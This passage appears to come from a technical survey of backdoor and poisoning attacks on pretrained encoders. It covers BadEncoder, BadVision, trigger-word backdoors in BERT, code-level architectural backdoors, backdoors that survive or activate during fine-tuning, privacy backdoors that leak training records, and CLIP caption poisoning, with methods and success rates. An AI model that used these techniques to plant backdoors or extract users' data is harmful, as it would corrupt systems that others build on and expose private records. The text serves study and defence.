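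The attack also worked on encoders that other people use. After Jia and colleagues altered an ImageNet encoder released by Google, attack success rates on the three tasks ranged from 98.93% to 99.99%. They altered CLIP using CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, one for every 8,000 captioned images in CLIP's own training set. Classifiers trained on the altered CLIP encoder gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of triggered images in all three tasks, and their accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most 0.4 percentage points.

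In zero-shot classification with CLIP, the attack succeeded on 99.82% to 100% of triggered images, but these results aren't equally informative. On house numbers, the clean classifier was too inaccurate to deploy. It was right only 11.73% of the time, close to guessing among ten digits, and it already gave the attacker's answer for 53.55% of triggered images. The STL10 result is much stronger evidence, because the clean classifier was 94.60% accurate and chose the target for only about 10% of triggered images. Altering the encoder raised that share to 99.96% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Jia and colleagues achieved this by altering only the image encoder, so the text encoder's embeddings of the class descriptions stayed the same.

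### Why the reference image matters

To see what each term of the loss contributes, Jia and colleagues repeated the default test with one term missing.

| Term removed | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| $L_0$ (triggered images match the reference) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| $L_1$ (reference keeps its original embedding) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| $L_2$ (ordinary images keep their embeddings) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

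Without $L_0$, nothing connected the trigger to trucks, so the attack failed. It also failed without $L_2$, even though that term doesn't involve the trigger, because training without it damaged the encoder so badly that the classifier no longer recognised the reference photograph as a truck. Triggered images presumably still resembled the reference image, but this no longer caused the classifier to label them "truck". Without $L_1$, the reference image's embedding could drift during training, and the attack worked only some of the time.

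The same dependence is clearer in a test with three photographs of trucks from the web. Jia and colleagues built a separate backdoored encoder from each one. The attack's success rate was 99.73% with the first photograph (as in the default test), 11.64% with the second, and 0.23% with the third. Ordinary accuracy was about 76% each time. The difference was that the user's classifier recognised only the first photograph as a truck.

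BadEncoder therefore makes the encoder represent an image with a white square much like one particular photograph. The square isn't tied directly to the label "truck", so the result depends on how the user's classifier labels that photograph, which the attacker can't be sure of in advance. Using all three photographs together brought the attack success rate back to 99.24%, so an attacker can reduce this uncertainty with little extra effort.

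A low attack success rate also doesn't mean that the encoder is safe. About 10% of the test images are trucks, so a classifier that ignored the trigger would have labelled roughly that share as trucks. A rate of 0.23% suggests that the trigger made the classifier mislabel nearly all the real trucks, so the backdoor probably did damage even though the attacker missed the intended class.

In all these tests, the classifier was new and the encoder stayed frozen. Jia and colleagues pasted the square onto image files digitally, which is a reasonable model of an attacker who uploads pictures to a website. Their results don't measure how well a sticker on a real road sign would work, since it would appear at different sizes and angles and in different light.

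### Vision-language models

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack that aims to make a vision-language model describe a picture of the attacker's choice. This requires closer control of the encoder's output than an attack on a classifier does. A classifier can use an embedding of about 512 numbers, and the attacker only has to push that embedding into the right region. A vision-language model writes free text from a more detailed output, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers.

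Liu and Zhang's attack uses a loss similar to BadEncoder's. One term pulls the encoder's output for triggered images towards the clean encoder's output for a target picture, which stays fixed during training. Another keeps the outputs for ordinary images unchanged. Liu and Zhang replaced BadEncoder's white square with faint noise that changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. They optimised the noise against the clean encoder before changing any weights, so that the weights would need smaller changes. A further term, meant to evade detectors, reduces the encoder's response to other noise patterns.

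The attack was tested on LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4, which uses an EVA encoder. An attack counted as successful if the caption mentioned the main content of the target picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The success rate was 100% for LLaVA on all five image collections and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4. In one example, a photograph of a parked bus was described as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa.

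Liu and Zhang also tried optimised noise of the same strength on clean encoders. It almost never worked for MiniGPT-4, but for LLaVA, which uses CLIP, it produced the target in 10% to 53% of captions, depending on the collection. The backdoor still made a large difference, though with CLIP an attacker could sometimes have succeeded without altering the encoder.

Across eight benchmarks of captioning, question answering and object recognition, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6% in LLaVA, while performance on ordinary images fell by an average of 1.4 points. LLaVA answered 14.73% of open-ended questions about triggered images correctly. In a driving example from Liu and Zhang, the clean and backdoored systems were asked whether a car could keep its speed. The clean system described vehicles waiting at a red light and answered no, while the backdoored system described a tree-lined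 road and answered yes. The language model's reasoning was sensible in both cases, but the backdoored system applied it to a different scene.

Because the backdoor is in the encoder, it can spread to other models that use the same encoder. Liu and Zhang planted a backdoor in an encoder for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. When they put that encoder into the 13-billion-parameter version, the attack worked every time with no further training. Two other attacks, which altered different parts of the model, did not transfer between the two sizes.

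An attack is easier if it only has to cause failures. Liu and Zhang took two hours to make an untargeted version, which moves the embeddings of triggered images away from their normal values. LLaVA's accuracy on one question-answering benchmark was 77.6% without the trigger and 0.5% with it.

Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder, an older method, to the same goal. It worked about 99% of the time on EVA but only 2.2% of the time on CLIP, where it also ruined LLaVA's ordinary performance. They had matched the total strength of BadEncoder's white square trigger to that of their own faint noise, so the result may understate how well BadEncoder can work. Still, a high success rate with a ten-class classifier doesn't guarantee the same result in a vision-language model.

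### Text and speech encoders

BadEncoder's attacker has to guess which tasks users will have. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement for text encoders such as Google's widely used BERT. BERT adds a marker to the start of each text, and classifiers commonly use the output vector at that marker to represent the whole text. Shen and colleagues trained BERT to produce a fixed vector $V$ there, such as all ones, whenever a trigger word appeared. For everything else, training penalised any departure from the outputs of a frozen copy of the clean model.

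The vector $V$ does not correspond to any label when the attacker chooses it. Once a user trains a classifier, the classifier assigns a label to every vector, including $V$. The attacker can then try the trigger on the finished system and see which label it returns.

An attacker who wants one specific label can plant several triggers tied to different vectors. Suppose a two-label classifier computes $w\cdot V + b$ and picks a label by its sign. A second trigger tied to $-V$ gives $-w\cdot V + b$, which has the opposite sign unless the offset $b$ is large, so the two triggers usually produce different labels. With eight triggers tied to evenly spread vectors, Shen and colleagues reached on average 95% of the labels in a four-class news task and 67.8% in a nine-class YouTube task. Sixteen triggers raised the nine-class figure to 82%.

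Text also differs from images in that the same trigger can appear several times, and a trigger often has less effect in a longer text. Shen and colleagues counted how many copies they had to insert to change the model's answer. With nine rare words as triggers, the average was 2.40 for Amazon reviews and 1.88 for tweets. With shorter triggers, long emails in two spam datasets required five or six copies on average, which a reader might notice. The attack also worked on five other text models. When BERT was used to find names in text, adding a trigger reduced its accuracy on the names from 98.47% to zero.

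These users fine-tuned the whole model, as is normal for BERT, on about 8,000 texts. The backdoor generally survived, though a very large fine-tuning set removed it. Shen and colleagues also traced the backdoor to BERT's transformer layers, which process the vectors that BERT first looks up for each word fragment. When they combined the clean lookup table with the backdoored layers, triggered texts still produced the attacker's vector. The backdoored table with clean layers behaved like a clean model. Inspecting the lookup table would therefore have missed this backdoor.

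*Patronus* (2025) plotted the outputs of BERT models with this kind of backdoor and found that triggered texts formed a dense cluster, well apart from clean ones. Such a cluster would be expected, since the backdoor training maps many different texts to the same output, and defenders can look for it.

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, used a cruder method. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and they continued this training on sentences that contained a trigger, with the correct answer replaced by a random word. They report a worst-case performance drop of 100% across ten kinds of task. *UOR* (2023) points out that this method mainly disrupts the model and doesn't steer it towards a chosen label. It would suit an attacker who wants a spam filter to fail, but not one who wants a particular wrong answer.

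Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to audio. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) studies speech language models built on four audio encoders, including WavLM and Whisper, on tasks such as transcription and emotion recognition. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) studies triggers that an attacker could produce physically. The basic method applies to audio encoders too, because it depends on being able to change an encoder's outputs through further training, not on the kind of input.

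### Backdoors in the model's code

The attacks described so far all change learned weights. A model also needs code that specifies the calculations to perform with those weights, and providers often distribute the two together. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an attacker can put the backdoor in the code and leave every learned weight unchanged.

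They added a small calculation at one layer of the model. If $\phi(x)$ is the layer's normal output, the altered model uses

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = \phi(x) + T(x)\,s$$

The added term is $T(x)s$, where $T(x)$ is 1 if a trigger word appears in the text and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is a fixed vector. Briglia and colleagues found $s$ without any training. They ran the model on two small sets of prompts, one that produced the behaviour they wanted and one that didn't, and took the difference between the average outputs. For one attack, 32 pairs of prompts were enough. When the trigger is absent, the added term is zero and the model gives its usual answers, so accuracy tests are even less likely to detect this change than BadEncoder, which slightly alters ordinary embeddings.

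The attack worked well on models that answer questions about images. When the trigger was present, Qwen3-VL refused every harmless request, and LLaVA refused 98.7% and 99.8% of them on two datasets. In another test, both models classified every harmful image as harmless. The trigger in these tests was the word "image". Real users would set off the backdoor by accident with such a common word, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a rarer one.

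A test on image search is closer to ordinary encoder reuse. Briglia and colleagues altered the text encoder of BLIP, a model that matches captions to pictures, so that a trigger would make searches favour pictures of women. The share of top results showing women rose from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share of searches that found the correct picture fell from 34.8% to 11.7%. Stronger steering made both effects larger. A user might well notice that triggered searches had become worse, even without suspecting an attack.

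These experiments tested the added code in text encoders and language models, using only text triggers, so they don't directly show that the same attack works in an image encoder. Other groups had already built architectural backdoors into classifiers, and nothing in the formula is specific to text.

The learned weights can match the original encoder's exactly, in which case any test of those weights alone will give the same result as for a clean model. The only trace in Briglia and colleagues' version is the vector $s$, which they store next to the weights but outside the list of trainable parameters that common inspection tools display. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove the trigger check, because the check has no trainable parameters.

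The change makes up only 1% to 1.5% of one file, which anyone can open and read. Briglia and colleagues asked 14 machine learning practitioners, most of them PhD students, to review clean and backdoored files for two models, BLIP and Qwen3-VL. Nobody raised a security concern in the first 15 minutes. Ten of the 14 preferred the backdoored BLIP file to the clean one, and eight preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL file. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

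Twenty minutes is much less than a proper security audit would take, and 14 people are too few to estimate a detection rate. But the reviewers had an easier task than most users, because they already had the right files. The study is decent evidence that a quick read isn't enough.

If a trusted implementation of the model already exists, users can do better by loading the downloaded weights into it and discarding the code that came with them. This removes this kind of backdoor without anyone having to find it, but it won't work for a new design that only its provider has implemented. Some models on Hugging Face load only if the user allows the provider's code to run, and Briglia and colleagues note that legitimate models from Microsoft and Salesforce require the same permission. Users can therefore learn very little from the request about whether the code is safe.

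### From attack success to risk

An attack success rate of 99.73% is easy to misread as a measure of danger. The chance that a given input to a deployed system sets off a backdoor and gets the attacker's answer is roughly

$$P(\text{encoder altered}) \times P(\text{trigger present} \mid \text{altered}) \times \text{attack success rate}$$

The experiments measure the last factor. The researchers altered the encoder themselves and added the trigger to every test image, which set the other two factors to 1. Their results show that someone with full control of a real encoder can, with modest resources, plant a backdoor that works in systems other people build from it. The experiments did not measure how many attackers have done so. Jia and colleagues state that their attack applies only when a user takes an encoder from an untrusted source.

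Shen and colleagues tested one step of the attack outside the laboratory by uploading their backdoored text models, clearly labelled as such, to Hugging Face. They could publish the models freely, and anyone could download them. Hugging Face confirmed that the threat was serious. An attacker could therefore have easily distributed such a model in 2021, but only a survey of published encoders could show whether anyone had.

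## Experiments on what happens when the user fine-tunes the encoder

Jia and colleagues kept the encoder frozen when they tested BadEncoder, so the user's training couldn't alter the backdoor. Many users fine-tune the encoder instead, and a common hope is that further training on clean data will remove a backdoor.

There is good reason to hope that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor. Each training step changes the weights to reduce errors on the user's data. None of that data contains the trigger, so training does nothing to maintain the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. If ordinary images use the same weights as that link, training will change those weights and may overwrite the link.

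But a backdoor may also sit in weights that ordinary images barely use. A ReLU unit with input $x$ computes

$$h=\max(0,\; w\cdot x+b)$$

A ReLU unit outputs zero when $w\cdot x+b$ is negative, and small changes to $w$ or $b$ don't affect that output, so training on such an input doesn't update them. A unit that outputs zero for every clean image and responds only to the trigger could therefore remain almost unchanged after a lot of clean fine-tuning. Real backdoors probably rely only partly on such units, so researchers have to measure how much of a backdoor survives.

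### Backdoors that fine-tuning weakens or removes

Ning, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hibernated Backdoor*, fine-tuned classifiers of handwritten digits that had been backdoored with three older attacks, each with a success rate above 99%. They used 15 passes over a tenth of the clean training data. Training only the final layers cut the success rates to between 43% and 63%, and training the whole network cut them to between 19% and 23%. A clean network gave the attacker's answer for only 0.18% of triggered images, so nearly all of the remaining success came from the backdoor.

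Fine-tuning worked better against the Latent Backdoor, which Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) describe in *Regula Sub-rosa*. The attack targets users who freeze a network's early layers and train only the last few. The attacker changes the early layers so that, at one internal layer, any image with the trigger produces nearly the same features as photographs of the target class. The layers that the user trains then treat the two alike. In one test, the researchers used smartphone photographs of American stop signs to alter a network for German traffic signs. They then retrained its last two layers to classify American signs, as a user would, and the network labelled every triggered image as a stop sign.

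In a face-recognition test, Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor at the 14th of 16 layers. The attack success rate was 100% when they froze the first 14 layers and 0% when they trained any layer before the 14th. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 99% to 0% when the user trains every layer.

With this defence, accuracy on ordinary images fell as Yao and colleagues trained more layers on the same number of photographs, because a large network can easily overfit a small dataset. A user doesn't know which layer holds the backdoor, so the safest choice is to train them all, but many people download an encoder because they have too little data for that. An attacker could also use the model's instructions to recommend freezing the affected layers. Such advice would look normal, since tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last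 layer.

### Backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning

Shen and colleagues' text backdoors, which tie trigger words to fixed output vectors, generally survived full fine-tuning. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, extended a similar attack, NeuBA, to images. They chose triggers that users' data would rarely contain, so that fine-tuning on clean data would have little effect on the response to them. They fine-tuned whole networks on two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. The triggers still worked on 100% of images in both vision networks, and on 92% to 100% of texts. Each figure is the attack's best result from five training runs.

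Jin and colleagues got a very different result with NeuBA. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to sort aerial photographs into 45 kinds of scene. Afterwards the network misclassified 7.46% of triggered images and 7.43% of ordinary ones, so the trigger had stopped working. The two groups used different networks, tasks and numbers of classes, and their results don't show which difference mattered.

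Other attacks use fine-tuning to switch the backdoor on. The model does not respond to the trigger at release, so even a user who tested the right trigger then would see nothing wrong. In the Hibernated Backdoor, Ning and colleagues set the weights so that fine-tuning on clean data changes them in much the same way as training on the backdoor would, which activates it. On handwritten digits, the attack success rate rose from 0.16% before fine-tuning to about 98% after, and 100 clean images were enough to cause the change. On ten-class sets of photographs, the final rate was between 90% and 99%.

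Another version of the backdoor responds only to fine-tuning on one kind of data, such as a particular user's. Its success rate stayed below 5% when at most 40% of the fine-tuning images were of that kind. Someone who fine-tuned the model on general data and then looked for a backdoor would therefore probably miss it.

FAB, by Gloaguen and colleagues, has the same aim in language models. It uses meta-learning to choose the released weights based on how the model will behave after more training. When Jin and colleagues adapted FAB to images, the trigger often worked before fine-tuning but became less effective afterwards. On the aerial photographs, its success rate fell from 97% to 22% with ResNet-50 and from almost 100% to 2% with CLIP. A trigger with no effect would also score about 2%, because roughly 2% of the photographs belonged to the target class. These results do not fairly measure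 how well FAB works in language models, which it was designed for.

### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues designed the Poison-then-Hide attack to target users who fine-tune the whole encoder on a task quite different from its original one. The attacker trains the encoder on the user's likely task and the backdoor together, so that both depend on the same features, and then suppresses the response to the trigger before release. When the user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data for that task, training uses the shared features again and can restore the backdoor. Encoders that had learned the user's task better before release tended to have higher attack success rates after fine-tuning, which fits this explanation, but the researchers say they have not established the mechanism.

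The experiments used four encoders. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were trained on labelled images, so they are not self-supervised. The CLIP encoder had been trained further on ImageNet labels, so only DINOv2 was in its original self-supervised form. The six datasets covered everyday objects, house numbers, aerial scenes and microscope images of tissue. The main results are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

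The ordinary attack success rate also counts images that really belong to the target class, so Jin and colleagues report a stricter measure as well, the flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{number of non-target images that the trigger changes to the target label}}{\text{number of non-target images}}$$

The flip rate counts an image as changed only if the model gave it a different label without the trigger. It differs most from the ordinary measure of attack success when there are few classes. The tissue task has two possible answers, and the attacker's target was "no tumour", which could delay a patient's treatment. With ResNet-50, the Latent Backdoor reached 57% on the ordinary measure but had a flip rate of only 1.89%, so the trigger had almost no effect.

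When the attacker's and user's images were separate samples from the same dataset, Poison-then-Hide's ordinary success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 54% for ResNet-18 on house numbers to 98% for ResNet-50 on tissue. For ResNet-50 on aerial scenes, it rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87% after. The 0.01% is weaker evidence that the backdoor was dormant than it seems, because the model was not yet a working classifier for aerial scenes. Before fine-tuning, it classified only about 2% of ordinary scenes correctly, roughly what guessing among 45 classes would achieve.

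In a harder test, the attacker used one collection of aerial photographs and the user fine-tuned on another. Both collections included the target class, "parking lot".

| Encoder | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate | Flip rate (95% confidence interval) | Best flip rate of an earlier targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.00% | 94.11% | 87.46% (± 1.55) | 17.93% |
| CLIP | 92.27% | 61.04% | 48.91% (± 17.34) | 0.62% |
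| DINOv2 | 91.34% | 55.78% | 39.74% (± 9.21) | 5.29% |

The attack therefore worked on a self-supervised encoder, but less than half as often as on ResNet-50. The results for CLIP also varied a lot between runs.

In some tests, Poison-then-Hide had no clear advantage over the older attacks. With ResNet-50 on tissue images from a hospital outside the user's training data, its flip rate was 72%, compared with 63% for the Hibernated Backdoor and 58% for FAB, and the confidence intervals overlapped. On house numbers, the three attacks' ordinary success rates were within two points of one another. Some of the older attacks can therefore still work after full fine-tuning. Even when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on about 200 times as many house numbers as the attacker had used, the success rate was 55%.

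Jin and colleagues also made a single run with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If $W$ is a matrix of original weights, the user's model computes with $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than $W$. The run adapted a ResNet-18 to house numbers by training only 2.54% of the parameters. Accuracy was 96.21% and the attack success rate was 54.98%, close to the 54.10% average for full fine-tuning. The run shows that LoRA can leave a working backdoor, but one run of one small network, with no flip rate, can't show how often this happens.

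### Where Poison-then-Hide fails

The attacker has to predict the user's task, choose a class that the user will include, and collect suitable images. An attacker targeting a particular hospital or carmaker might be able to do this, but someone who uploads a general-purpose encoder for anyone to download usually can't.

Jin and colleagues used digits to test how close the guess has to be. They planted a backdoor using photographs of house numbers, with the digit 2 as the target. After they fine-tuned the encoder on house numbers, the flip rate on those images was 45.22%. When they tested the same models on MNIST's handwritten digits, the flip rate fell to 1.07%, although the models still read 89% of the digits correctly. When they fine-tuned the encoder on MNIST instead, the flip rate was 0.04% and accuracy was 99.39%. Both datasets contain the same ten digits, so a change in visual style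 was enough to defeat the attack. The ordinary success rate in the last test was about 10% because about a tenth of the digits are twos.

The backdoor can also disappear if the user trains on the images that the attacker poisoned, without the trigger and with their correct labels. In a separate test, the flip rate was 99.64% when the user's data included none of those images, 6.40% when it included three quarters of them, and zero when it included them all. This could happen if the attacker and the user used the same public dataset, but the user cannot arrange it.

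Whether the attack survived fine-tuning also depended on the type of trigger. Fixed patterns such as random noise worked before release but mostly stopped working after fine-tuning. The successful trigger was a faint pattern the researchers had optimised for models that had already been fine-tuned. As in the BadEncoder tests, they added it only to image files, not to physical objects. Most detectors and repair methods they tried did poorly against it, although one designed for CLIP worked well.

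### Pretrained models that leak the user's data

Fine-tuning also stores information about the user's data in the weights. A privacy backdoor is a change to a pretrained model that makes this information easier to extract. The attack can succeed without the model misclassifying anything.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, built one from simple units like the one described earlier. If an input $x$ activates the unit, one step of training changes the unit's weights and offset by

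$$\Delta w=-\eta g\,x,\qquad \Delta b=-\eta g$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ measures how strongly the model's error depends on the unit's output. Dividing $\Delta w$ by $\Delta b$ gives $x$, the user's data. In an ordinary network, later inputs would change the same weights and obscure this record. Feng and Tramèr designed units that switch off after capturing one input, so the record can last through thousands of further training steps.

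They put 64 of these units into a small network and trained it on everyday photographs. Most of the images they recovered were indistinguishable from the originals. A vision transformer yielded recognisable greyscale versions of its fine-tuning images. BERT, which they had fine-tuned on short questions, yielded nearly complete sentences, including one about how to determine the date of Easter.

Feng and Tramèr needed the fine-tuned model's weights for these recoveries, which an attacker would have if the user published the model or shipped it inside an app. They also assumed the user trains the whole model. The backdoor reduced accuracy, and in transformers a unit that failed to switch off could ruin the model. The published results come only from runs where the model stayed useful, so they don't show how often an attacker would succeed.

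An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs recovers much less. Feng and Tramèr recovered a photograph from a small network with fewer than 10,000 queries, but they did not extend this to transformers. They could also determine with certainty whether one chosen item had been in the fine-tuning data, an attack called membership inference.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, tested membership inference on CLIP and several language models, using only queries to the fine-tuned model. Their attacker picks records of interest and alters CLIP so that it makes unusually large errors on them. If the user's data includes one of those records, fine-tuning sharply reduces the error on it, and the attacker can detect the drop. For language models, they found that making the model memorise the records in advance worked better. Fine-tuning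 then reinforces the records in the user's data, while the model tends to forget the others.

The main measure was the share of the user's training records that an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. For CLIP fine-tuned on half of ImageNet, tampering raised this share from 18.8% to 50.3% and changed the final accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Wen and colleagues also inserted invented patient records into the fine-tuning data of ClinicalBERT, a text encoder for medical notes, and there tampering raised the share from 2.4% to 93.3%. The attacker must already have the record and learns only whether the user trained on it. This can still do harm, because a patient's presence in a dataset about one disease may reveal a diagnosis.

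Users can limit such leaks with differentially private training, which caps each record's influence and adds noise. Roughly, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number that sets the strength of the guarantee. Some developers accept values above 8, although the factor at 8 is already nearly 3,000, because they expect real attacks to fall far short of the limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that an attack with a backdoored model can come close to that limit. The attack did not violate the guarantee, but a guarantee with such a large $\varepsilon$ offers little protection when the pretrained model is untrustworthy.

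### Choosing between a frozen encoder, LoRA and full fine-tuning

A user who freezes the encoder keeps any backdoor that already works at release, as the BadEncoder results show. A backdoor that needs fine-tuning to activate may be less of a problem for this user. Ning and colleagues found that the Hibernated Backdoor worked better when they trained more layers, but it still worked when they trained only a few. Jin and colleagues focused on users who train the encoder, so their results don't show whether training a linear probe would activate Poison-then-Hide.

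Freezing does stop the encoder's weights from recording the user's images, because those weights never change. The classifier on top can still reveal which records the user had. Wen and colleagues measured this for several ways of adapting a model:

| Model | What the user trains | Records identified, clean model | Records identified, tampered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Linear probe | 2.4% | 32.4% |
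| CLIP | Whole model | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo (language) | LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-Neo (language) | Whole model | 4.9% | 87.4% |

Training fewer weights reduced the leak in both models, but with a linear probe or LoRA, tampering still made the leak more than ten times as large. A version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at very low precision lowered the share for the tampered language model to 4.9%, but slightly reduced performance.

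The evidence on LoRA is the most limited. LoRA leaves the original weights in place, so a backdoor might survive intact, but the correction it adds could also weaken or activate the backdoor. For image encoders, the only evidence here is the single ResNet-18 run. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work. Wen and colleagues tested it on a language model, so their LoRA result isn't directly comparable with their linear-probe result on CLIP.

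Full fine-tuning removed the Latent Backdoor and greatly weakened several ordinary ones, so it is the best of the three choices against those attacks if the user has enough data. But Poison-then-Hide worked under full fine-tuning, and Feng and Tramèr recovered whole images in the same setting. Training for longer isn't a reliable fix. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that, with another kind of data-stealing backdoor in language models, attackers could extract more of the user's data as fine-tuning increased from one pass to ten.

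None of these experiments compares all three methods on one encoder against the same attacks, so they don't support a general ranking. The choice depends partly on how much data the user has and whether it is private. A firm with plenty of public traffic-sign photographs has good reason to train every layer. A hospital with a few thousand private scans has more reason to freeze the encoder, and if it does fine-tune, it should keep the resulting weights private.

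## Experiments in which the attacker can only add training data

A web contributor has much less power than a dishonest provider or a republisher, and can't be sure that the poisoned pictures will end up in the training set. But the attack can work even when the provider is honest. *BadCLIP++* (2026) calls it the more realistic attack for CLIP-type models, because open-source models often depend on huge, loosely labelled datasets that are hard to clean thoroughly.

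Researchers study this attacker by adding poisoned items to a public dataset and training an encoder on it from scratch with a standard method. They don't test whether an attacker could get the items into a provider's dataset. An attacker might do this by, for instance, buying an expired web address that a dataset still links to, though the provider's filters might remove some of the items. The success rates in these experiments are for the case where every poisoned item ends up in the training data.

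### Poisoned captions

An attacker might want a model to classify a photograph of a dog as a basketball. In supervised training, the attacker can label the photograph "basketball", and the classifier can fit that example only by giving the wrong answer. If the attacker instead pairs the photograph with a caption about basketball in CLIP's training data, training can move the photograph's embedding towards the caption's, the caption's towards the photograph's, or both. The attack succeeds only if training changes the image encoder, which produces the photograph's embedding.

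Carlini and Terzis dealt with this by pairing the same photograph with many different captions that mention the target class. Write $v$ for the photograph's embedding and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ for the captions' embeddings, all with length 1. The total similarity that training tries to raise is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\cdot t_i = v\cdot\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i\Big)$$

If the caption embeddings stay fixed, this is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as their sum. Training can therefore fit all $n$ pairs by moving only $v$. It could instead move the $n$ caption embeddings, but genuine photographs of basketball with similar captions would tend to pull those back.

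Carlini and Terzis trained an open-source version of CLIP on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. They picked a target photograph at random and a wrong class at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They found the captions by searching the dataset for the class name. Most were suitable, but a few were misleading, such as one that described a basketball hoop on a rural house.

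With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million, 40% of the trained models gave the photograph the attacker's label in zero-shot classification. That is about 13 of 32 models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. Even 25% is far higher than the roughly 0.1% expected from random guessing.

To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis used a different photograph in each poisoned pair and pasted the same small checkerboard onto all of them, covering less than 1% of the picture. The poisoned pairs therefore had only the checkerboard and the target class in common. The researchers could test several targeted photographs on a single model, but each model could hold only one backdoor, so they needed 32 models per poisoning rate for the backdoor experiments. Testing three rates took almost 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

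At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or 300 pairs, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The embeddings of two unrelated photographs normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but adding the checkerboard to both raised it to 0.78, so the encoder was responding mainly to the checkerboard.

Carlini and Terzis also trained linear probes on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. With targeted poisoning, the probe was vulnerable exactly when zero-shot classification was, but with backdoors, zero-shot classification could be vulnerable even when the probe was not. They did not explain why. It may be because zero-shot classification compares an image with a caption, while a probe learns each class from photographs. Training on the poisoned pairs moves triggered images closer to captions about the target class, but not necessarily closer to photographs of it. This can't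 be the whole explanation, though, because the same argument seems to apply to targeted poisoning, where the two methods agreed. A linear probe may be somewhat safer from this backdoor, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

### A replication with mixed results

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, with "banana" as the target class. They could collect only 2.3 million of the dataset's pairs because many of its links had expired. With a ResNet-50 image encoder and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the checkerboard worked on 100% of test images.

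That is twice the success rate in the original experiment, and two differences between the set-ups could explain the gap. Huang and colleagues wrote the poisoned captions in the same form as the standard class descriptions that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a banana". Carlini and Terzis assumed that a backdoor attacker doesn't know those descriptions. They also averaged their results over 32 models. The computing time that Huang and colleagues report is enough for about one model per attack, and a single model can't show how often an attack fails.

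With a vision transformer, the design that most newer encoders use, the results were much less even. Huang and colleagues tested several triggers on both designs, at the same poisoning rate for each trigger:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard on images whose captions already name the target | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
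| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Faint overlaid cartoon | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Periodic pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |

The ordinary checkerboard attack reached 99.8% on the vision transformer, but it needed a poisoning rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate used on ResNet-50. Targeted poisoning of one photograph succeeded on both designs at 0.01%. The transformer was therefore vulnerable, but an attacker who doesn't know which design the provider will use can't assume that every trigger will work.

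In the attack in the table's first row, every poisoned picture shows what its caption describes, and the only change is the checkerboard. Someone who checked that captions matched their pictures would therefore find nothing wrong. The attack worked almost as well as the mismatched version on ResNet-50, although it needed seven times as many pairs.

An attacker can also put the trigger in the text. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned CLIP's training data so that a search query containing a certain word or sentence would return pictures from the attacker's chosen class. In the best case, the top result belonged to that class for 98.68% of triggered queries. They also improved targeted poisoning by choosing captions whose background details suited the target class, reaching a success rate of up to 95.83%. They point out that text is usually copied intact, whereas websites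 often crop or compress pictures, which may damage a visual trigger.

### Poisoned images without captions

Encoders such as SimCLR learn from images alone, so the attacker has no caption to name a class. The attacker can instead exploit random cropping, which produces the two views of each image that the encoder learns to match. Suppose a picture has a truck on the left and a coloured square on the right. If one crop shows only the truck and the other only the square, the encoder learns to treat the two as similar. A truck classifier later trained on that encoder will tend to label anything with the square as a truck.

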